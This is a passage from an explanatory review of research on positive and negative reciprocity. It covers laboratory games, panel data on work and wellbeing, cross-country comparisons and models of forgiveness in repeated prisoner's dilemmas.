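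*An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity* checks Offerman's result. It measures what each participant thought others expected him to do, which Falk and Fischbacher's theory needs as an input, and then uses that theory to estimate the responses. Like Offerman, it finds a stronger effect for negative intentions. This partly answers the objection that the players simply held different beliefs in the two cases.

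### Children who cannot yet read intentions

Joanna Schug, Haruto Takagishi and colleagues found signs that small children are better at revenge than at gratitude. One might expect the reverse if intentions matter more for punishing than for rewarding, because small children are still learning to work out what others think.

In one study, 104 Japanese preschoolers, aged about four and a half on average, took a test of theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe and want. Each child watched a cartoon in which a girl puts away a ball and leaves the room, and a boy then moves it. The child had to say where the girl would look for the ball. The correct answer was the place where she had left it, since she would falsely believe it was still there, and 51% of the children gave that answer.

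The children then played an ultimatum game in pairs, face to face, for two fruit-scented erasers. A child who received an unfair offer (no erasers) could either let the other child keep both or push a lever that sent them to the experimenter. Of the 25 children in this position, 8 pushed the lever, compared with 2 of the 27 who were offered at least one eraser. The child who had received the offer then unexpectedly got two more erasers and could divide them freely with the other child.

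After a fair offer, children who passed the false-belief test were much more likely to share in return than those who failed. After an unfair offer, passing made no difference to what children gave, and those who passed were no more likely to push the lever, if anything less. Schug and colleagues interpret this as support for two distinct processes, since passing the test was associated with only one kind of reciprocity.

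However, a child who pushed the lever lost nothing, because the unfair offer had left her with nothing anyway, while a child who shared gave up an eraser. So understanding other minds may help children to give something up for somebody else, whether the reciprocity is positive or negative. Also, only 52 children were in the role that showed reciprocity, and about half of them faced each kind of offer.

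The experiment also doesn't contradict Offerman, because every unfair offer was deliberate. It shows that small children retaliate without needing to understand what another child believes, but not whether they would have spared a child who was unfair by accident. Studies of older children suggest that they often wouldn't. In experiments by Berna Güroğlu and others, which Schug and colleagues summarise, participants aged 10, 13, 15 and 20 played the ultimatum game, and the younger ones were more likely to reject unfair offers that nobody had intended. Children may therefore use intentions first to recognise kindness and only later to excuse harm, and by adulthood a lack of intent makes a large difference to how people respond.

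### Gratitude or pressure?

Some of what looks like returning kindness is reluctance to look mean. Malmendier and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 65% of people share money with a stranger, and 80% share with a stranger who has just given them a small gift. Most of the 80% would have shared without the gift, many because saying no is embarrassing, and even the 15% who share only after the gift may feel obliged rather than grateful.

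An experiment at Berkeley tested this with a double-dictator game. One player first decided whether to give a partner $1 out of $2 or nothing, and neither knew that anything would follow. The partner then became the dictator and divided $10 between the two of them. A control group played only the $10 game. In half the sessions, the dictator could instead leave with the whole $10, and the other player would never learn that there had been anything to share. A dictator who wants to give to someone who was kind to her has no reason to leave, but one who would give only because the other player is watching does.

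In all, 192 pairs played the double game and 91 pairs the simple one, each under a single set of conditions.

| How the partner had treated the dictator | Average gift, no exit | Average gift, with exit | Left | Stayed and gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | $2.00 | $1.21 | 50% | 11% |
| Gave $1 | $2.39 | $1.71 | 32% | 3% |
| Gave nothing | $0.70 | $0.31 | 59% | 20% |

Nearly a third of the people who had just received a gift left when they could, and the average gift fell by 29%. So second movers in a trust game, which has no exit, probably send back a good deal of the money under pressure. But the exit didn't shrink the effect of the partner's earlier kindness on giving, which was $0.39 without an exit and $0.50 with one. Pressure raised giving about equally whether or not the partner had been kind, so subtracting what people give to a partner with no history removes most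 of its effect.

In the model that Malmendier and colleagues fitted to the data, the pressure to give weakened after unkind treatment. This may partly explain why unkindness seems to have the larger effect. A kind partner adds some goodwill to an existing obligation, while an unkind partner removes the goodwill and much of the obligation. A fifth of dictators whose partner had given them nothing stayed in the game and gave nothing. They would have earned the same by leaving, but staying meant that the other player found out what they had done.

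In the double-dictator game, which response looks stronger depends on whether the money partners had kept earlier is counted. Without the exit, unkind treatment lowered the average gift by $1.30, which was statistically significant, and kind treatment raised it by $0.39, which was not. But the partner who gave nothing had kept $2, and the partner who gave $1 had kept $1. Counting this money, partners with no history finished with 20% of the total, kind partners with 28.3% and unkind partners with 22.5%. On this count the effect of kindness is close to significant and the effect of unkindness disappears. Unkind partners finished slightly ahead of those with no history because dictators could not take back what these partners had kept.

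Neither way of counting is obviously right. The first measures how generous the dictator was with the money in front of her, and the second measures how well off she left both players overall. The two treatments also may not have been equally far from neutral, because someone who thinks that $2 should be split equally sees giving $1 as ordinary decency and refusing to give it as an insult.

Other evidence limits how much social pressure can explain. Malmendier and colleagues note that when Joël van der Weele and others let second movers plausibly deny responsibility for failing to reciprocate, it had little effect on what they did. Similar excuses make people noticeably less generous when they are dividing money with a stranger. People may find it harder to ignore a sense of having been treated well or badly than a general duty to share.

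### Anger and the price of acting on it

Anger is the usual explanation for why unkindness might provoke the stronger response. If people punish because they are angry, the angriest should punish most, and whether the punishment has any effect should matter little. Vincent Buskens and colleagues tested both predictions in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*. In ten sessions of 14 to 18 people, participants played 48 rounds with changing partners. Half the rounds were ultimatum games and half were impunity games, in which the proposer keeps her share even if the other player refuses. Proposers chose between an equal split and 80:20 without knowing which game they were in, so unfair offers were equally common in both.

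Second movers rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game and 6.5% in the impunity game. Yet they reported more anger in the impunity game, where their average rating was 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, between "a little" and "moderately". Unfair offers increased activity in the facial muscles that produce a frown, but people who frowned more were not more likely to reject. A brain signal that appears about a quarter of a second after a worse-than-expected offer predicted rejection better. This signal was strongest in people who generally care about others' payoffs.

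Perhaps people were angrier in the impunity game because they could do nothing about the offer. If so, their ratings, given after playing, do not show how angry they were when they chose. But the gap between 33.3% and 6.5% is hard to explain by anger alone, and it is proportionally larger than the one in Yamagishi's experiments.

Ning Ma and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions*. They suspected that participants in earlier impunity games refused unfair offers partly because an experimenter could find out what they had chosen. So they had 427 students in Hefei, China, open an envelope in a cubicle and either take the money in it or leave it. Depending on the group, an experimenter watched or the student was alone, and the proposer would or would not learn of the choice. (The proposers were fictitious, though the students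 did not know this.)

Among people offered 2 yuan out of 10, between 53% and 59% refused when someone could see their decision, and 31.3% refused when nobody could. An audience makes people more willing to stand up to bad treatment, much as it makes them more willing to share in dictator games. Anger remains as the explanation for the substantial share who refused unobserved.

It may be an overestimate, though. The students also stated on a sheet what they would do with every possible split, and among those in complete privacy, 7.6% said they would refuse an equal split and 26.1% said they would refuse 9 yuan out of 10. Anger at being cheated can't explain refusing 9 yuan. Some students may have felt awkward about taking so much, or ticked boxes carelessly. Whatever the reason, it could also explain some of the refusals of 2 yuan.

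That leaves a large gap between 6.5% in one laboratory and 31.3% in the other. The students in Hefei faced one offer, with the actual banknotes in front of them. Buskens's participants faced repeated offers and switched between a game where refusing had an effect and one where it had none, which must have made it obvious when refusing was pointless. An angry impulse may well make some people refuse once but not repeatedly.

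Price matters for both kinds of reciprocity, but the evidence doesn't show that it matters more for one than the other. Punishment was common in the moonlighting game, where it was cheap relative to its effect, and it cost the preschoolers nothing. But Malmendier and colleagues report that in ultimatum games in several countries, people still reject low offers when the stakes are as high as several months' wages. Cox and Deck, in *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*, found that whether positive reciprocity appeared did not depend on how much money was involved.

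### Settings where the asymmetry changes

Cox and Deck compared 692 people in 11 versions of two-person games, designed to separate reciprocity from other reasons for caring about another player's payoff. Positive reciprocity depended on social distance, which is roughly how anonymous the players are to each other and to the experimenter. Negative reciprocity depended on the wider context of the decision. The type of reciprocity that is stronger under one set of conditions may therefore not be stronger under another. Abbink's players sat in different buildings under pseudonyms, about as much social distance as an experiment allows, and this distance may have reduced the rewards they gave.

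Evidence from the workplace is mixed. Malmendier and colleagues report field experiments in which a surprise gift raised workers' effort, at least at first, and other work suggesting that a surprise wage cut has a stronger and more dependable effect. *Toward an understanding of the relative strengths of positive and negative reciprocity* (Al-Ubaydli, Gneezy and colleagues, 2010) reports the opposite result from a laboratory labour market, where workers responded more strongly to good treatment than to bad. These workers had reputations to protect and were in a weak position, as workers are when jobs are scarce.

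A worker who fears for her job has reason to hide her resentment and display her gratitude, so the experiment may reflect how self-interest changes people's behavior more than how they would like to respond. Still, many jobs put workers in this position. Kindness would seem to have the stronger pull if reciprocity were measured only among such workers, and unkindness would if it were measured only among anonymous players who can punish at little cost.

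### Unequal averages and a single trait

Even if punishment were stronger on average after every correction for price, perception and pressure, it would not follow that there are two traits, because the people most inclined to reward could still be the most inclined to punish. The same applies to Guala's evidence that punishing is rarer.

In the formula, suppose each person has a weight, *Y*, for kindness and a larger weight, λ × *Y*, for unkindness. If λ is 3 for everybody, people punish far more readily than they reward, even though the two weights are perfectly correlated. This would refute the theory of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger as they wrote it, but a one-trait theory that included λ could still explain it. Equal averages would not support a single trait, since two unrelated weights can have the same mean.

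The experiments on strength and intentions mostly can't show whether reciprocity is one disposition or two. In the moonlighting game and the double-dictator game, each second mover responded to only one act, so the results don't show whether the people who punished a taker are the ones who would have repaid a giver. The difference in how much intentions matter doesn't settle the question either, because everyone might excuse accidental harm more than they discount accidental help, and by the same amount.

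Variation in λ from person to person counts against a single trait. If λ varies independently of *Y*, and by as much in proportional terms, the correlation between the two weights (taking logarithms) is about 0.71. For the correlation to be as low as 0.2, which is about the highest value that fits comfortably with the surveys and games, λ would have to vary nearly five times as much as *Y*. Almost all the differences between people in how readily they punish would then come from λ, which is unrelated to how readily they return a favour.

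## How do the lives of positive and negative reciprocators differ, and how do societies?

The German panel in which gratitude and vengefulness were almost uncorrelated also covers people's jobs, friendships and satisfaction with life. If both scores reflected a single readiness to repay, they should be associated with similar lives. Dohmen and colleagues found mostly the opposite in the 2005 answers.

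The table shows how each outcome changes with one more point on the seven-point scale for positive or negative reciprocity. The coefficients come from their 2006 working paper and control for the other kind of reciprocity and for characteristics such as sex and schooling. An asterisk marks coefficients that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | One more point of positive reciprocity | One more point of negative reciprocity |
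|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | +0.22 | −0.03* |
| Chance of having worked overtime in the past month | +2.1 percentage points | −1.2 percentage points |
| Overtime hours per week | +0.21 | −0.02* |
| Days off sick in 2003 | −0.17* | +0.43* |
| Days off sick in 2004 | −0.06* | +0.51* |
| Chance of being unemployed | −1.0 percentage point | +0.7 percentage points |
| Monthly labour income | +2.0% | +0.6%* |
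| Number of close friends | +0.22 | −0.08 |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | +0.17 | −0.10 |

Negative scores are more spread out than positive ones, so the two are easier to compare per standard deviation. One standard deviation more positive reciprocity goes with 0.16 more points of life satisfaction, a 0.9 percentage point lower chance of being unemployed and a 1.9 percentage point higher chance of working overtime. One standard deviation more negative reciprocity goes with 0.15 fewer points of life satisfaction, a 1.0 percentage point higher chance of being unemployed and a 1.8 percentage point lower chance of working overtime. Someone one standard deviation above average on both scales therefore has about average life satisfaction and about average chances of being unemployed and of working overtime. A score that added the two together would predict almost nothing about these outcomes,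 although each predicts something by itself.

### Hours and pay

In the working paper by Dohmen and colleagues, people who report more positive reciprocity earn more. Each point on the scale from 1 to 7 goes with 2% more income, so someone with the top score earns about 13% more than someone with the bottom score. Hardly anyone scores 1, though, and a difference of one standard deviation goes with less than 2% more income. In the introduction, they wrote that people with the bottom score earn about 14% more than people with the top score, but this must be a slip, because their abstract and regression both show the opposite.

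Even this small advantage comes from working longer. Monthly income is hourly pay multiplied by hours, and when Dohmen and colleagues compared people who worked the same number of hours, the 2% fell to 0.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They found no link between reciprocity and hourly pay either. One more weekly hour went with about 3.2% more income, so the drop of 1.5 percentage points implies that each point of positive reciprocity goes with nearly half an hour more work a week. (The table gives a smaller figure, 0.22 hours, because that comparison holds income constant.)

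Dohmen and colleagues interpret this as the gift exchange seen in laboratory experiments, in which workers repay a good wage with effort. But the figures would look the same if grateful people were conscientious and worked late for any employer. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether grateful people work harder only when their employer treats them well.

*Homo Reciprocans Revisited* (Zheng, 2017) summarises such a check from the published version of the paper. Among workers who considered their pay fair, those with higher positive reciprocity were more likely to work overtime, but negative reciprocity had no significant relation to effort among those who considered their pay unfair.

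Temperament as well as pay may affect whether workers call their pay fair. Zheng therefore estimated what each worker would earn at the going rate for people with similar characteristics, and counted an employer as generous if it paid more. Unpaid overtime rose with pay above this reference wage, and rose faster for workers with higher positive reciprocity. The effect is tiny. For a worker with a positive reciprocity score of 6.88, close to the maximum, a 1% rise in the hourly wage went with 1.8 more minutes of unpaid overtime a month, so a 10% rise would go with about 18 minutes.

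Zheng found no corresponding effect of negative reciprocity among workers who earned less than the reference wage. That may be partly because many workers had no unpaid overtime to cut. The average was 6.7 hours a month with a standard deviation of 13.2, so many probably did none.

A well-paid worker may also work hard out of self-interest, because she has a good job to lose. Fahn, Schade and Schüßler (2017), in *What Drives Reciprocal Behavior?*, used retirement to separate this motive from gratitude. In their model, an employer can promise a bonus for effort that no court could verify, and the worker believes the promise only if breaking it would cost the employer enough in future profits. As retirement approaches, fewer future profits are at stake, so the promise becomes less credible. The employer then relies more on a generous fixed wage, which raises effort only among people who return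 kindness. Positive reciprocity should therefore affect effort more towards the end of a career.

The 2005 panel data fit this prediction. Among 7,019 employees aged 25 to 65, a one-standard-deviation increase in positive reciprocity went with a 1.8-percentage-point higher chance of working overtime. From age 60, the effect was 8.4 percentage points larger, though the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 2 to 15. Fahn and colleagues admit that 60 is a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, but they found the same pattern with other cutoffs, with unpaid overtime, and in the 2010 and 2015 waves. The later waves make it unlikely that the result is peculiar to one generation. A remaining difficulty is that people still working at 60 have often chosen to, and grateful people may stay on for employers they like.

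Reciprocity seems to matter less for running a business. In *Trust, Positive Reciprocity, and Negative Reciprocity*, Caliendo, Fossen and Kritikos (2010) tested whether these three traits affect who becomes an entrepreneur and who gives up, and singled out trust as the one that matters. Entrepreneurs trusted other people more than employees did, but much less than managers did.

### Unkind employers

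In the 2008 version of their paper, Dohmen and colleagues noted that people with strong negative reciprocity are more likely to be unemployed but do not earn less when they have a job. They may quit after unfair treatment that others would put up with, or employers may get rid of them before they can retaliate. Employers have some reason to fear retaliation, since Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas traced a dangerous rise in defective Bridgestone/Firestone tyres to the worst period of a long labour dispute.

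The sick-leave figures are weak evidence of quiet retaliation. Both coefficients for negative reciprocity are significant only at the 10% level. They also overstate the difference in days actually taken, because the estimation method allows for the many people who took no sick days. A worker who takes half a day more each year may just be ill more often, although Dohmen and colleagues adjusted for self-reported health.

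Unemployment could also cause negative reciprocity. Someone who has just lost her job has a fresh grievance and may be more likely to agree that she would take revenge for a serious wrong. To rule this out, researchers need to study people who were harmed for reasons unrelated to their character.

Montizaan, Dohmen and colleagues (2015) studied negative reciprocity among Dutch public-sector workers in *The impact of negatively reciprocal inclinations on worker behavior*. In 2006 the government ended generous early-retirement terms for anyone born in 1950 or later. A typical employee who retired at 62 years and three months would get 64% of his former pay instead of 70%, while a colleague born days before the cutoff kept the old terms. The workers knew whom to blame because the state, their employer, had made the reform.

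Montizaan and colleagues surveyed 5,287 men born in 1949 or 1950 and asked them how well the statement "At times, I have difficulties motivating myself in my job" described them. Men who had lost pension rights were less motivated than the others, and the gap was larger among those with high negative reciprocity. Among the men who had lost rights, those one standard deviation higher in negative reciprocity were 0.14 points less motivated on a five-point scale. Positive reciprocity made no difference to how men reacted to the loss of pension rights.

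On average, the men who had lost pension rights described themselves as no more vengeful than those who had not. This makes it more plausible that negative reciprocity comes before the reaction to bad treatment and is not caused by the treatment. However, a cut in a future pension is less severe than losing a job, and the survey took place two years after the reform.

The men's loss of motivation may have been disappointment rather than retaliation, but two comparisons suggest that fairness mattered to the negative reciprocators. Their reaction was almost four times as strong in organisations where many colleagues had kept the old terms, although this difference fell just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.065). It was also stronger for men born in the first quarter of 1950 than for men born later that year, but this difference was far from significant.

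These results seem to conflict with Zheng's finding that negative reciprocators do not respond to low pay, but the two situations differ. A worker may never learn that similar people earn more elsewhere, or may have knowingly accepted the wage when he took the job. The pension cut deliberately took away something workers already had, and second movers in laboratory experiments respond most strongly to that kind of harm.

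### Friends, happiness and good nature

The results on friendship and happiness are among the most striking in the German data, but they are weaker evidence about reciprocity than the pension study. A grateful and forgiving person, one standard deviation above average on positive reciprocity and one below on negative, is about 0.6 points more satisfied with life than someone with the opposite scores. That is more than half of the 1.1-point gap between employed and otherwise similar unemployed people.

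General goodwill could explain all of this. In the earlier surveys, people with more of it tended to have higher positive and lower negative reciprocity scores, and they probably also make friends more easily and enjoy life more. A regression that includes both reciprocity scores but not goodwill would then give the two scores opposite signs, as in the table, even if repaying people in kind had no effect on happiness. Goodwill is a less convincing explanation when the effect of a score depends on how an employer has treated people, as it did with the pension cut and with pay above the reference wage.

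Happiness could also come first. People with many friends receive many favours, so they have more occasions for gratitude and fewer for revenge. People were asked about their friends in 2003, two years before they were asked about reciprocity, so their friendships may have shaped their answers about reciprocity. Zheng's figures for a longer period count against this to some extent. The correlation between people's 2005 and 2010 scores was 0.37 for positive reciprocity and 0.48 for negative, not far below the 0.42 and 0.64 for people who answered again after a few weeks. Most of what is stable over a few weeks is therefore also stable over five years, during which many people's circumstances must have changed.

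Another problem is that both the reciprocity scores and the outcomes are self-reported. The wish to make a good impression, or a good mood that day, may affect both, which would produce the life-satisfaction results even if reciprocity and life satisfaction were unrelated. The problem is less serious for unemployment and hours of work, which are harder to embellish.

Random error, by contrast, makes real effects look smaller. If the retest correlations are a fair guide to reliability, a one-standard-deviation difference in true positive reciprocity would have an effect about 50% larger than the figures above, and the same difference in true negative reciprocity would have an effect about 25% larger. The corrected effects would still be modest.

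### Gratitude at other people's expense

Positive reciprocity may be good for the person who has it, but it is less clearly good for everyone else, because a person may repay a favour with something that belongs to others. Vriend, Said and colleagues (2020), in *The Dark Side of Relational Leadership*, studied this possibility in the workplace. They asked 164 people in the United States to imagine a supervisor they got on with either well or badly, and then to rate how readily they would repay that supervisor's favours and injuries. Some then said whether they would bend the truth to make the supervisor look good, and the rest said whether they would do so to make themselves look good.

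Vriend and colleagues then surveyed 269 Dutch employees about their real supervisors. They asked about the relationship first, about reciprocity two months later, and about unethical intentions four months after that. Spacing the questions out reduces the influence of a passing mood. The table shows how many standard deviations each intention rose or fell with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of reciprocity.

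| | Unethical for the supervisor, US | Unethical for the supervisor, Netherlands | Unethical for oneself, US | Unethical for oneself, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reciprocity | 0.30 | 0.23 | −0.37 | 0.12 |
| Negative reciprocity | 0.00* | 0.05* | 0.48 | 0.20 |

In both the American and Dutch studies, the people most inclined to return a supervisor's favours were also the most willing to mislead others for the supervisor's benefit. Negative reciprocity was associated with dishonesty for one's own benefit but had no detectable link with dishonesty for the supervisor. The results differed only for the link between positive reciprocity and self-serving dishonesty, which was negative in the American study and positive in the Dutch one. Vriend and colleagues suggest that culture may explain this difference, or that people who have been good to their supervisor feel entitled to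 act dishonestly for themselves.

In the American study, participants read in the description of the good supervisor that they were willing to do more than necessary for him because he was willing to do something extra for them. That comes close to instructing them to be grateful, so the effect of a good relationship on positive reciprocity is partly built into the design. The link between gratitude and lying for the supervisor is less open to this objection, and it appeared again in the Netherlands, where participants were not told how they felt. However, both studies measured what people said they would do, and admitting that one might exaggerate the boss's successes is very different from falsifying accounts.

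Whether self-serving dishonesty counts as negative reciprocity is also debatable. Vriend and colleagues argue that a badly treated employee gets even by breaking the rules her supervisor is supposed to enforce. But an employee can make herself look better than she is without hurting her supervisor, and she might do it because a bad relationship leaves her with no reason to hold back.

The Dutch data are also relevant to whether positive and negative reciprocity are one trait. The correlation between them was 0.17, even though people with a good supervisor tended to score higher on positive reciprocity and lower on negative. Holding the quality of that relationship constant raises the correlation to about 0.2, the highest value that fits comfortably with the earlier surveys and games.

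### Countries and herders

Societies differ in how they teach people to repay others, and Germany's division into two political systems provides a small test of how much that matters. Dohmen and colleagues compared panel members who had lived in East Germany in 1989 with otherwise similar people who had lived in the West. In 2005 the two groups did not differ in positive reciprocity, and those from the East scored only 0.08 points lower on negative reciprocity. People who had lived abroad in 1989 differed more from the western group, scoring 0.11 points higher on positive reciprocity and 0.35 points lower on negative. But migrants are not a random sample of the countries they leave, and those who feel insecure in their position may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that they take revenge.

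In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) compared average answers to the Global Preferences Survey across 76 countries. They found that countries whose people reported more negative reciprocity had more frequent armed conflict.

Vengefulness may contribute to war, since feuds and reprisals keep many wars going. But war may itself make people more vengeful, because it leaves them with serious wrongs to avenge. Poverty and weak courts could also cause both, because people who can't rely on the police have more reason to retaliate themselves. Even if countries whose people are more vengeful on average fight more wars, the most vengeful people in each country need not be the ones who start them or fight in them.

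The questions may also mean different things in different places. Averaging a thousand answers removes most of the random error in a country's score, but it does not remove any national tendency to answer boldly or modestly.

Historical evidence avoids part of the difficulty, because a present-day war cannot change how people made a living centuries ago. Cao, Enke and colleagues (2021), in *Herding, Warfare, and a Culture of Honor*, started from an old idea in social psychology that a reputation for revenge protects a herder's livelihood. A thief can drive off a herd in one night but cannot steal a field of standing grain so quickly, and a herder who lets one theft pass invites others. Parents in herding societies would therefore have good reason to teach their children to retaliate, and the habit might persist after people stop herding.

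Cao and colleagues used ethnographic records, folklore, conflict data and international surveys to test whether a history of herding is linked to conflict and revenge. They found that the descendants of herders have more frequent and more severe conflicts today and say they are more willing to take revenge. These findings support the idea that how people earn their living can affect negative reciprocity, which would explain why societies might differ in vengefulness without differing in gratitude.

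The finding does not show that vengefulness causes the conflicts. People tend to herd animals where the land is too dry for crops, and communities on dry land may also fight over water and grazing. Herding regions are often far from the capital too, so the state may do little to keep the peace there. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Surveying the same communities before and after a conflict would give stronger evidence, because it could show whether fighting broke out in the places that were already more vengeful.

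## How do rewarding and punishing affect cooperation and conflict over time?

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, researchers can trace round by round how one act of retaliation leads to the next, which they cannot do by comparing countries or regions.

Suppose Ann and Bob play for a very long time and each reacts only to the other's last move. Let *p* be the probability that a player cooperates after the partner cooperated, and *q* the probability that the player cooperates after the partner defected. A positive reciprocator has a high *p*. A negative reciprocator has a low *q*, though here she can only withhold cooperation, not pay to punish. Perfect tit-for-tat has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.

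### The long-run rate of cooperation

Ann and Bob have the same *p* and *q*, and in some round each cooperates with probability *s*. Ann therefore sees Bob cooperate with probability *s* and defect with probability 1 − *s*, and her chance of cooperating in the next round is

next *s* = *p* × *s* + *q* × (1 − *s*) = *q* + (*p* − *q*) × *s*.

In the long run the rate settles at a value that no longer changes from one round to the next. Setting the next *s* equal to the current one and solving gives

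*s* = *q* ÷ (1 − *p* + *q*).

*Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) gives a general formula for two agents with different values of *p* and *q*, which reduces to this one when the agents are identical.

If both players use tit-for-tat but do the opposite of what they intended 5% of the time, *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.05. Their long-run rate of cooperation is 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 50%. If they still return cooperation 95% of the time but cooperate after 30% of defections, the rate is 0.30 ÷ 0.35, or about 86%. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 and 0 if only one defects), players in the first pair average 1.5 per round and those in the second about 1.86.

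Making mistakes rarer does not raise tit-for-tat's long-run cooperation rate. If each player slips once in a thousand rounds, *s* is 0.001 ÷ 0.002, which is still 50%. The decline takes longer, because the distance from the long-run rate is multiplied by *p* − *q* each round, and *p* − *q* is closer to 1 when mistakes are rarer. A pair that starts out cooperating gets halfway to the long-run rate in about 7 rounds with 5% errors and in about 350 rounds with 0.1% errors.

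### How a mistake becomes a feud

Suppose Ann and Bob each copy the other's last move, and Ann defects by accident while Bob cooperates. In the next round Bob defects and Ann cooperates, then Ann defects and Bob cooperates. The two keep taking turns defecting, as *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes. Only another mistake ends the pattern. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, both go back to cooperating. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by accident, both defect until one of them makes another mistake. Over a long enough game, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half taking turns.

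When Ann defects instead of cooperating, Bob's chance of cooperating in the next round falls by *p* − *q*, Ann's chance in the round after that falls by (*p* − *q*)², and so on. On average, her defection causes (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p* + *q*) extra defections. An accidental defection therefore causes nine more between the tit-for-tat players with 5% errors, and fewer than two between the pair that forgives 30% of defections.

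*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) simulates evolving populations and finds that repetition strongly favours cooperation among agents with fixed responses to the partner's last move, but that this advantage disappears if they make any errors. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) compares limited retaliation with defecting permanently after one defection, and finds that the advantage of limited retaliation grows as players make more mistakes.

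### What limits forgiveness

A partner can exploit an agent that forgives everything. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) derive the limit on forgiveness in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*. Each time a player cooperates, they lose *c* and their partner gains *b*. Bob cooperates with probability *p* after Ann cooperates and *q* after she defects. Each additional time Ann cooperates, she therefore loses *c* but raises Bob's rate of cooperation by *p* − *q*, which is worth *b* × (*p* − *q*) to her. If she is selfish, she cooperates only if *p* − *q* is greater than *c* ÷ *b*.

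In the game above, cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, so Bob's *p* − *q* has to be above a half. If his *p* is 0.95, he can forgive up to 45% of defections before his partner would do better by defecting every time.

| *q*, with *p* at 0.95 | Cooperation between two such agents | What each earns per round | What a partner who always defects earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.10 |
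| 0.15 | 75% | 1.75 | 1.30 |
| 0.30 | 86% | 1.86 | 1.60 |
| 0.45 | 90% | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 0.60 | 92% | 1.92 | 2.20 |

Most of the benefit of forgiveness comes early. Forgiving 30% of defections instead of 5% raises each agent's earnings by 0.36 a round. Going from 30% to 60% adds only 0.07, while the reward for exploiting the agents rises steadily. The limit on forgiveness also depends on how valuable cooperation is. If cooperating gave the partner 10 instead of 2, and nothing else changed, Bob could forgive up to 85% of defections.

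Positive and negative reciprocity therefore have different effects. The long-run ratio of cooperation to defection is *q* ÷ (1 − *p*), so two pairs of agents with the same *p* − *q* can cooperate at very different rates. Halving how often an agent fails to return cooperation doubles this ratio, as does doubling how often she forgives defection. But a higher *p* also makes Bob harder to exploit, while a higher *q* makes him easier to exploit, so an agent who wants more cooperation should make sure she reliably returns it before she considers forgiving more.

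Populations of learners seem to go through these steps in the same order. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents that played against one another and kept adjusting their *p* and *q* to raise their own payoffs. All the agents quickly stopped forgiving. When they all learned at the same speed, the population went on to unconditional defection. When some learned more slowly than others, enough agents were still returning cooperation at that point for cooperating to raise an agent's payoff. The population then moved to a *p* near 1 and a *q* near a half, which is about as forgiving as it could be without inviting exploitation.

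Too much kindness can also undo cooperation. In the simulations by Tkadlec and colleagues, agents copy others who earn more. Once defectors have died out, agents who always cooperate do just as well as those who retaliate, so they can spread by chance, and defectors then return to exploit them. Cooperation was more stable when agents occasionally tried strategies at random, because this kept a few defectors around, and retaliators do better against defectors than unconditional cooperators do. These agents are very simple and, unlike people, remember only one round, but the models give a reason why a society of grateful and entirely forgiving people might not last.

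### Paying to reward or punish

Unlike the agents in these models, people can also pay to reward a cooperator or punish a defector. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011), in *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, combined 187 results from experiments that compared cooperation in a group game with and without rewards or punishment. They measured each effect by *d*, the difference in average cooperation divided by the standard deviation.

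| Setting | Effect of punishment on cooperation (*d*) | Effect of reward on cooperation (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Played once | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Played repeatedly | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Costly to give | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Free to give | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Overall, reward and punishment did not differ significantly in their effects on cooperation, and the effects were almost equal in repeated games. There is less evidence on reward, though, with 33 results compared with 154 for punishment. Balliet and colleagues suggest that costly sanctions work better than free ones because paying for them shows that the person cares about the group.

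Two experiments in the collection have been especially influential. In 2002 Fehr and Gächter had participants play a public goods game for six rounds in groups of four that changed every round, so punishers had little to gain from improving someone's behaviour. Allowing punishment still had a large effect on cooperation (*d* = 1.35). In 2009 David Rand and colleagues kept the same groups of four together for 50 rounds and tested both punishment and reward. The effects were 1.61 for punishment and 1.41 for reward, but the two comparisons had only 26 and 54 participants, so either effect could really be the larger.

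Punishment does not increase cooperation everywhere. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the same public goods game with punishment in many countries. Balliet and colleagues report that punishment's effect on cooperation (*d*) was 2.14 among participants in Australia and 1.36 in the United States, but roughly zero in Oman, Greece and Saudi Arabia.

### What punishment does to earnings

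Cooperation is only worth having if it leaves people better off, and punishment uses up money. In the public goods game described at the beginning, a player who gives up one token to remove three from a free rider makes the group four tokens poorer. Because the experimenter doubles the pot, each extra token contributed makes the group only one token richer. The group therefore needs four extra tokens of contributions to break even on each token spent on punishment.

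Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether this happens, in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people and varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. They ran each version with and without punishment, and measured earnings on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes everything and nobody spends anything on sanctions.

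In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had, but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. Without the cost of punishing, contributions of 80% would have produced earnings of about 0.8, so that cost used up roughly a sixth of the maximum possible gain from cooperating. In a second wave, contributions rose from 74% to 82% and earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, though the fall in earnings was just short of statistical significance.

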